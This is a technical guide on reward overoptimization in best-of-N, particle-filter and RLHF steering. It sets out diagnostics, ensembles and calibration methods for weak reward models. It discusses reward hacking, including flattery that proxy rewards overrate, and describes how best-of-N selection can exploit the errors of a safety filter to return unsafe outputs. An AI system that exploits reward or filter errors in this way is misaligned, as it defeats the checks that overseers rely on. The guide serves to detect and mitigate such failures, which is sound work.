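One experiment used a particle filter with 16 particles to steer Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards a proxy reward, either an aesthetic score or PickScore, which models human preferences. Two other preference models, HPSv2 and ImageReward, then scored the images, and the experiment also measured how varied the images were. Fine-tuned models generally reached high proxy scores but did poorly on the other measures. Guidance of a single image, the counterpart of reward-guided decoding, kept quality and variety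 but barely raised the proxy score. The particle filter did well on both the proxy and the other measures.

The gap in ImageReward scores was large in a further experiment where each method could request only 1,024 aesthetic scores. In one version, fine-tuning and the particle filter reached similar aesthetic scores (6.88 and 6.77), but their ImageReward scores were −0.31 and 1.25, respectively.

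The shared optimum suggests one reason fine-tuning lost variety. Suppose the target splits its probability evenly between two styles. A model that produces only one of them has KL(q‖π) = log 2, so it falls short of the optimum by β log 2, or about 0.69β. The objective hardly penalizes dropping a style, and once the model stops producing that style, it gets no more samples of it to learn from.

The evidence does not fully support the phrase "without reward over-optimization" in the title of Kim and colleagues' paper. All the quality measures are learned models, and HPSv2, ImageReward and PickScore are all trained to predict human preferences, so they may share errors. Kim and colleagues looked at sample images to check agreement with human taste, but they report no human ratings. They show only that scores from two other reward models gave no sign of over-optimization at the strengths they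 tested.

Kim and colleagues did not match those strengths either. They describe a grid search for their own method's β, but for most fine-tuning methods they kept close to the published settings. One of these methods usually collapsed into unrecognizable images by the end of training, even with a KL penalty, so they used checkpoints from before the collapse. An even earlier checkpoint would be a fairer comparison, since it might have had a lower aesthetic score and better results on the other measures.

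Their ablation also shows that a particle filter alone does not prevent overoptimization. Without tempering, the filter overoptimized the aesthetic score even with 32 particles and had a low ImageReward score, while the tempered filter scored well on both with 4 or 8 particles. Both versions have the same final target, so the difference came from how well a small number of particles sampled it. In a separate comparison with equal computation and PickScore as the proxy, the tempered filter beat best-of-N and a plain particle filter on both PickScore and HPSv2.

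Other generation-time methods for images have the same weakness. Tang et al. (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, adjust the initial noise to raise the reward. This sometimes produced high-scoring images that the original model would never generate, so they had to add a penalty for improbable noise.

Applying any of this to language models takes some caution, because the guided steps in Kim and colleagues' filter need a reward with a gradient. That is natural for images, which are made of continuous values, but not for text, which is made of discrete tokens.

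### Making the choice

None of these studies compares best-of-N, reward-guided decoding, particle filtering and RLHF on the same language model, with the same proxy reward and at matched strength. Gao and colleagues cover best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues test image versions of all four, but in two separate experiments. A fair test would vary each method's strength setting, grade all the outputs by the same true reward, and compare each method's peak score and the computation it needed. Until someone runs this test, claims that one family resists overoptimization better than another rest mostly on comparisons between a well-tuned method and a badly tuned one.

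Best-of-N is still a useful pilot for any of the others, because one pool of graded responses covers every smaller N. If the pool has S responses and i is a response's rank by proxy score, counting from the lowest, that response wins a random batch of N with probability

C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(S, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the grades by these probabilities gives the expected true reward for that N. If it falls within the range that the operator can afford to test, the reward model is not ready for RLHF, which will push harder. If it keeps rising, the proxy score at the largest N is a sensible first checkpoint for a training run, though graders still need to look at the trained model's own responses.

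Generation-time steering is the better starting point for a reward model that is new or changes often, since its mistakes affect only the requests that used it. RLHF makes more sense once grading has shown the reward to be reliable and there are many requests. A compromise is to search at generation time and then train the model on the results, as *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) does for image models. This removes most of the computation per response, but the model also learns to produce outputs that were scored too highly during the search.

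Operators often do both, since best-of-N works on top of almost any trained model. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that this can worsen reward hacking if the reward model is flawed. The tilted target shows by how much. Training at β₁ and then steering at β₂ with the same reward model multiplies the two exponential factors, which amounts to a single tilt with

1/β = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂.

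In the business-plan example, training at β = 0.5 raises the true reward from the base model's 0.38 to 0.62. Steering the trained model at β = 0.5 as well gives the target for β = 0.25, and the true reward drops to 0.26, which is worse than the base model even though each setting is safe alone. An operator steering a model someone else trained should therefore find out which reward model the developers used, and start with much lighter steering if their own is the same or closely related.

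## Checking and correcting a weak reward model before steering with it

A best-of-N pilot can show that a reward model is too weak for strong optimization, but it doesn't show what is wrong with the model or test the scores for unfinished text. The checks below start with the final score and then move to the sampler, because a better sampler can make the outputs worse if the target is wrong.

1. Grade outputs at several strengths, on prompts that played no part in choosing the settings.
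2. Read the highest-scoring responses.
3. If the method scores unfinished text, compare the scores of the process reward model (PRM) with how often the base model goes on to succeed.
4. If the method is a particle filter, log the effective sample size (ESS) and the number of surviving ancestors in every round.
5. Repeat the first check with a deliberately weakened reward model.

### Grades and the top of the ranking

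The strengths tested should include no steering and at least one setting stronger than the operator plans to use, because a curve that stops before its peak doesn't show where accuracy starts to fall. With 400 prompts and right-or-wrong grades, each accuracy has a standard error of up to 2.5 percentage points. The highest of several noisy averages is usually partly due to luck, so the operator should measure the chosen setting again on fresh prompts.

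Overrated responses are easier to find among the highest-scoring responses than in a random sample. In the 1-in-1,000 example, 100 random responses usually include none, while the ten highest-scoring responses out of 10,000 are mostly overrated. Reading the high-scoring responses also shows what kind of error the reward model makes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) found, among high-scoring wrong answers to grade-school math problems, long step-by-step solutions that left out the final answer in the required format. A simple format check before scoring would catch these.

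One graded pool of base responses can cover every β as well as every N. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the tilted target's gain in true reward over the base model is

Cov(r*, exp(r/β)/Z),

with the covariance taken over base responses. In practice, this means averaging the grades with weights exp(r/β) and subtracting the plain average. (Their printed estimator swaps the two rewards in one term, so an implementation should follow the theorem.) The estimate is only as good as the pool. In the business-plan example, a pool that happens to contain six vague answers, four critiques and no flattery would put the true reward at β = 0.25 at 0.97, when it is really 0.26.

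### Estimating the N curve from stored responses

The previous section's formula for reusing a best-of-N pool requires a grade for every response, but operators often have far fewer grades, such as one piece of user feedback per prompt. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the curve from one graded response per prompt plus a pool of ungraded ones. The method doesn't require access to the base model's probabilities, so it also works for a model behind an API.

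The estimate for each prompt has two parts. The first uses a cheap predictor of the grade, averaged over the winners of all possible batches of N from the pool. The second corrects the predictor's mistakes by adding

weight × (actual grade − predicted grade)

for the one graded response. The weight is how much more often best-of-N returns that response than the base model does. If a fraction F of base responses score no higher than it and a fraction G score strictly lower, the weight is (Fᴺ − Gᴺ)/(F − G), which the pool is enough to estimate. The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the predictor is bad. It does assume that the graded responses are ordinary draws from the same base model, so feedback only on answers that users chose to rate would bias it.

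Large N is hard to judge for the same reason as with HedgeTune: few of the graded responses come from the top of the ranking, where best-of-N makes its choice. On GSM8K, Schweisthal and colleagues had 3,973 graded prompts. By N = 256, the effective number of prompts, computed from the weights like an ESS, was only about 25, and doubling N again left about 10. As a rough guide, the effective number is the number of graded prompts times 2/N. (This counts prompts, not particles.)

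At N = 256, the 95% confidence intervals were 13 to 36 points wide across three base models and two reward models, but they contained the true accuracy only 75% to 90% of the time. Without the predictor, the intervals were 63 to 74 points wide. The predictor alone gave very narrow intervals, but from N = 4 onward they never contained the true accuracy.

An operator who can still order new grades can use them better by grading only the response the reward model scores highest for each prompt. With 256 responses to each of 200 prompts, this gives an interval at most 14 points wide, about as narrow as the best interval from 3,973 stored grades.

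Schweisthal and colleagues also compare two rules for picking N. The first picks the N with the highest estimate. The second, Safe Improvement, picks the N with the highest lower confidence bound on its gain over N = 1, and stays at N = 1 if no bound is positive. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Rule | Weak reward model (OASST) | Runs in which accuracy fell | Strong reward model (Skywork) |
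| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always N = 256 | −1.50 | 100% | +3.11 |
| Highest estimate | −0.82 | 73% | +2.91 |
| Safe Improvement | −0.19 | 14% | +2.23 |

With the weak reward model, N = 1 was the best choice. Safe Improvement should do harm at most 5% of the time, but that guarantee holds only for large samples. It did harm 14% of the time because the intervals are too narrow at large N. Allowing N = 512 as well raised the harm rate to 33%. It is safer to leave out any N for which the effective number of prompts is below about 100.

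### Scores and particles along the way

One can test a PRM by having the base model complete partial responses (prefixes) 20 times each and comparing the success rate with the PRM's score. The prefixes should have the lengths at which the filter will resample. Among prefixes that score about 0.8, about 80% of completions should succeed. Twenty completions estimate a single prefix's success rate only to within about 11 points, so the comparison works best on groups of prefixes with similar scores. For an exponential target, the score should be compared with the average of exp(r/β) over the completions. The completions must come from the model that will be steered, since a stronger model would succeed on prefixes that a weaker one can't finish.

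A PRM can pass this test and still be useless to a particle filter. Suppose two prefixes of an easy problem succeed 90% and 70% of the time, and two prefixes of a hard problem succeed 20% and 0% of the time. A PRM that scores the first pair 0.8 and the second pair 0.1 is perfectly calibrated on average, but its scores only separate the easy problem from the hard one. The filter compares prefixes of the same prompt, and this PRM scores those equally. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites an audit of best-of-4 selection on 5,000 prompts that found a similar problem with judges of finished responses. A judge's overall correlation with the labels badly overstated how useful it was for choosing among answers to one prompt. The comparison should therefore also be made prompt by prompt.

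The operator should log the filter's ESS just before each resampling, because ordinary resampling resets it to N. Chance alone removes some ancestors, so the ancestor count should be compared with that of a baseline run in which all scores are set equal. If the real run loses ancestors much faster in the first few rounds, early scores are deciding the outcome, and the completion test shows whether they are reliable enough to do so. Repeating the same prompt a few times with different random seeds shows how much the answer varies by chance.

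### Weakening the reward model on purpose

In the last check, the operator measures the safety margin by making the reward model somewhat worse and repeating the grading. If the best N drops from 64 to 8, then 64 was safe only while the reward model stayed as good as it was on the test prompts.

The test's result depends on how the operator weakens the reward model. Independent random noise rarely produces a downturn, so adding it to the scores makes a method look safer than it is. Retraining on fewer comparisons or on partly reversed labels is more realistic. The harshest test adds a bonus for a known bias, such as length or flattery. In the business-plan example, raising flattery's score from 2 to 3 cuts the true reward from 0.62 to 0.24 under the tilted target at β = 0.5. The same change has no effect on best-of-N, which uses only the ranking.

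### Combining several reward models

If the checks suggest that the final score is the problem, one option is to use several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) is an early test with small models. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved best-of-N results by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. They also avoided overoptimization, except when the ensemble averaged the scores and the labels were noisy. The more cautious rules took the lowest score or subtracted a penalty for disagreement among the models. In reinforcement learning, these rules prevented overoptimization with a KL penalty of 0.01, while a single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

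In the business-plan example, suppose two of three reward models score flattery 2 and the third scores it 0, while all three score the critique 1. Averaging the scores favors flattery, 1.33 to 1, while taking the minimum favors the critique, 1 to 0. However, taking the minimum also rejects any good answer that a single model underrates.

Running several full reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives the models a shared encoder with a separate linear output layer for each, and takes the minimum of the outputs. This needs far less compute, but no output layer can use information that the shared encoder fails to capture.

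Ensembles assume that the models make different mistakes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the errors are unbiased, the target built from the ensemble approaches the ideal one as the number of models grows, and that shared errors persist. Afrin and Shihab put numbers on this. If J models have errors of equal variance with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them is worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

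independent models. At ρ = 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 and no number of models is worth more than 2. Afrin and Shihab also bound how far the selected response falls short of the best of the N candidates. For errors with light tails, the bound grows like the standard deviation of the averaged error times √(log N). Five models at ρ = 0.5 lower it by 23%, and going from N = 16 to N = 64 uses up nearly all of that.

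Disagreement between the models can't reveal the errors they share. If every model adds two points for flattery, the scores are the same as if flattery were worth two points. Distinguishing these cases requires an outside grade, but a mistake in that grade looks like an error that all the models made. Afrin and Shihab address this by using two graders whose mistakes are unrelated, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, and computing the covariance between errors measured against one and errors measured against the other. The graders' noise then cancels on average.

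### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Yu and colleagues need only one reward model. Their method, caution, assumes that the reward model is reliable on typical responses and fails on unusual ones. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations at an early layer, using the base model's own responses as training data and no labels. On familiar text the prediction is good, and on unfamiliar text it is poor. The corrected score is

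r(y) − λ · (squared prediction error on y).

The penalty takes about as much computation as the reward. It applies to individual responses, whereas the pessimism of Huang and colleagues limits how far the whole output distribution can move.

They tested it on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward model known to be exploitable, and trained the predictor only on GSM8K. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N up to 512, then the accuracy at N = 512.

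| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

On GSM8K the correction clearly works. The headline gain of 15.5% is somewhat generous, because it is relative and compares caution's peak accuracy with the reward model's accuracy at N = 512. With both at N = 512, the gain is 9.6 points. On the two harder benchmarks, using the penalty without the reward model beat correcting the reward model, which is a good reason to include "penalty only" in any test.

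Accuracy is sensitive to the penalty strength λ. In a separate GSM8K run, weights of 0.6 to 0.8 kept accuracy at N = 512 above 80%. A weight of 0.2, which the paper's appendix lists as the standard setting, reached 72.5%, compared with 71.2% without a penalty. A more accurate predictor did worse because it learned to predict unfamiliar text too.

Some of the gain probably comes from formatting. The high-scoring wrong answers tended to omit the required answer line, and Yu and colleagues say that the penalty filters out badly formatted responses. One such wrong answer fell from 1st to 996th out of 1,000. An operator who already checks the format should expect a smaller gain.

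Caution fails when the overrated responses look ordinary. The predictor learns from the base model's output, so if 2% of that output is flattery in fluent, conventional prose, flattery may look familiar. Caution also penalizes correct answers that take an unusual route. Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified setting with linear rewards and normally distributed responses. Their proof assumes that the reward model errs only in directions that don't affect quality and were absent from the predictor's training data, which is nearly the same as assuming that the errors are unfamiliar.

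### Calibrating a pool of models and rewards

Wang and colleagues instead use true grades to decide how much to trust each score. Their method is called SLOP, for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool". It draws N candidates from the base model and picks one with probability proportional to

exp(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ − s₁).

Here s₁ is the candidate's log-probability under the base model, and each other score is either a reward or a log-probability under another language model. The final −s₁ corrects for sampling the candidates from the base model. The weights w maximize the average true reward on a calibration set, which has 200 prompts in the experiments. If there is only one reward model, its weight is nonnegative, and w₁ is fixed at 1, this is essentially the hedging method of Khalaf and colleagues.

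A reward model's weight can also be negative. Wang and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice science questions with a synthetic reward model whose accuracy they could set. The same setup can be used for the weakened-reward check. The base model alone answered 63.4% of the questions correctly. As the reward model got worse, its calibrated weight shrank. When the reward model's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, the weight turned negative and the method's accuracy rose again, because a reward model that is reliably wrong is informative. When the weights had to be nonnegative, the method fell back to the base model's performance.

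Their GSM8K experiment pooled four small language models and used no reward model. The table shows accuracy averaged over N from 20 to 200.

| Base model | One response | Strongest best-of-N baseline | SLOP, random pick | SLOP, highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
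| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

SLOP scored one to three points higher than the strongest baseline with the three weaker base models. But all three pools include Phi-3.5-mini as a scorer, and none of them reaches the 81.5% that Phi-3.5-mini gets by answering once. The experiment shows that calibration finds sensible weights, but it doesn't give a reason to build such a pool.

SLOP assumes that later prompts resemble the calibration prompts. It uses one set of weights for every prompt, so a reward model that is good at algebra and bad at geometry gets the same compromise weight for both. Negative weights are the riskiest, since they do harm as soon as someone fixes the reward model. Correlated errors limit SLOP just as they limit ensembles. In Wang and colleagues' model of the problem, accuracy stops improving as the pool grows unless the errors are independent.

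### When a safety model filters the candidates

Many systems add a second learned model as a safety filter, which rejects candidates it classifies as unsafe before the reward model ranks the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show that best-of-N can exploit the filter's errors too. The filter accepts a few unsafe responses, and if the reward model scores those highly, drawing more candidates makes best-of-N more likely to select one. This can happen even when both models are accurate on average.

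Whether increasing N returns more unsafe responses that the filter missed depends on the reward model. With the candidates and the filter held fixed, the share of returned responses that passed the filter but failed a separate safety check rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256 under one reward model, and fell to 6.8% under another. Pessimistic selection limits the increase but can't remove the unsafe responses the filter accepted, and with the second reward model it did slightly worse than best-of-N, at 8.7%. The useful diagnostic is again to check the top of the ranking, to see whether safe or unsafe responses score highest among those the filter accepted. This requires an evaluator other than the filter.

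### From symptom to action

| Symptom | Likely cause | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy reward rises, true reward falls | The reward model overrates some responses, so the target is wrong | Go back to the last strength at which grades were rising, read the top-scoring responses and correct the score. Don't add particles. |
| Both rewards are flat and the ESS is low | Weight collapse: too few particles for this target, or uninformative early scores | Raise β, shorten the steps or improve the PRM. Add particles only if the top-scoring responses are good. |
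| The ESS is good but correct answers are missing | Early resampling removed their ancestors, or the base model rarely writes them | Look for correct answers among independent base responses. If they are there, resample less often, temper the early scores or use chopthin. If not, change the base model or the proposal. |
| Results change greatly between runs | One early ancestor or a few rare, heavily weighted responses decide each run | Compare ancestors across runs and raise β. If the final score is sound, add particles. |
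| Several reward models agree, but graders disagree with them | The models share an error | Adding similar models won't help. Calibrate against outside grades. |
| Outputs pass the safety model but fail a separate check | Ranking favours the filter's mistakes | Lower N, and test another reward model and a better filter. |
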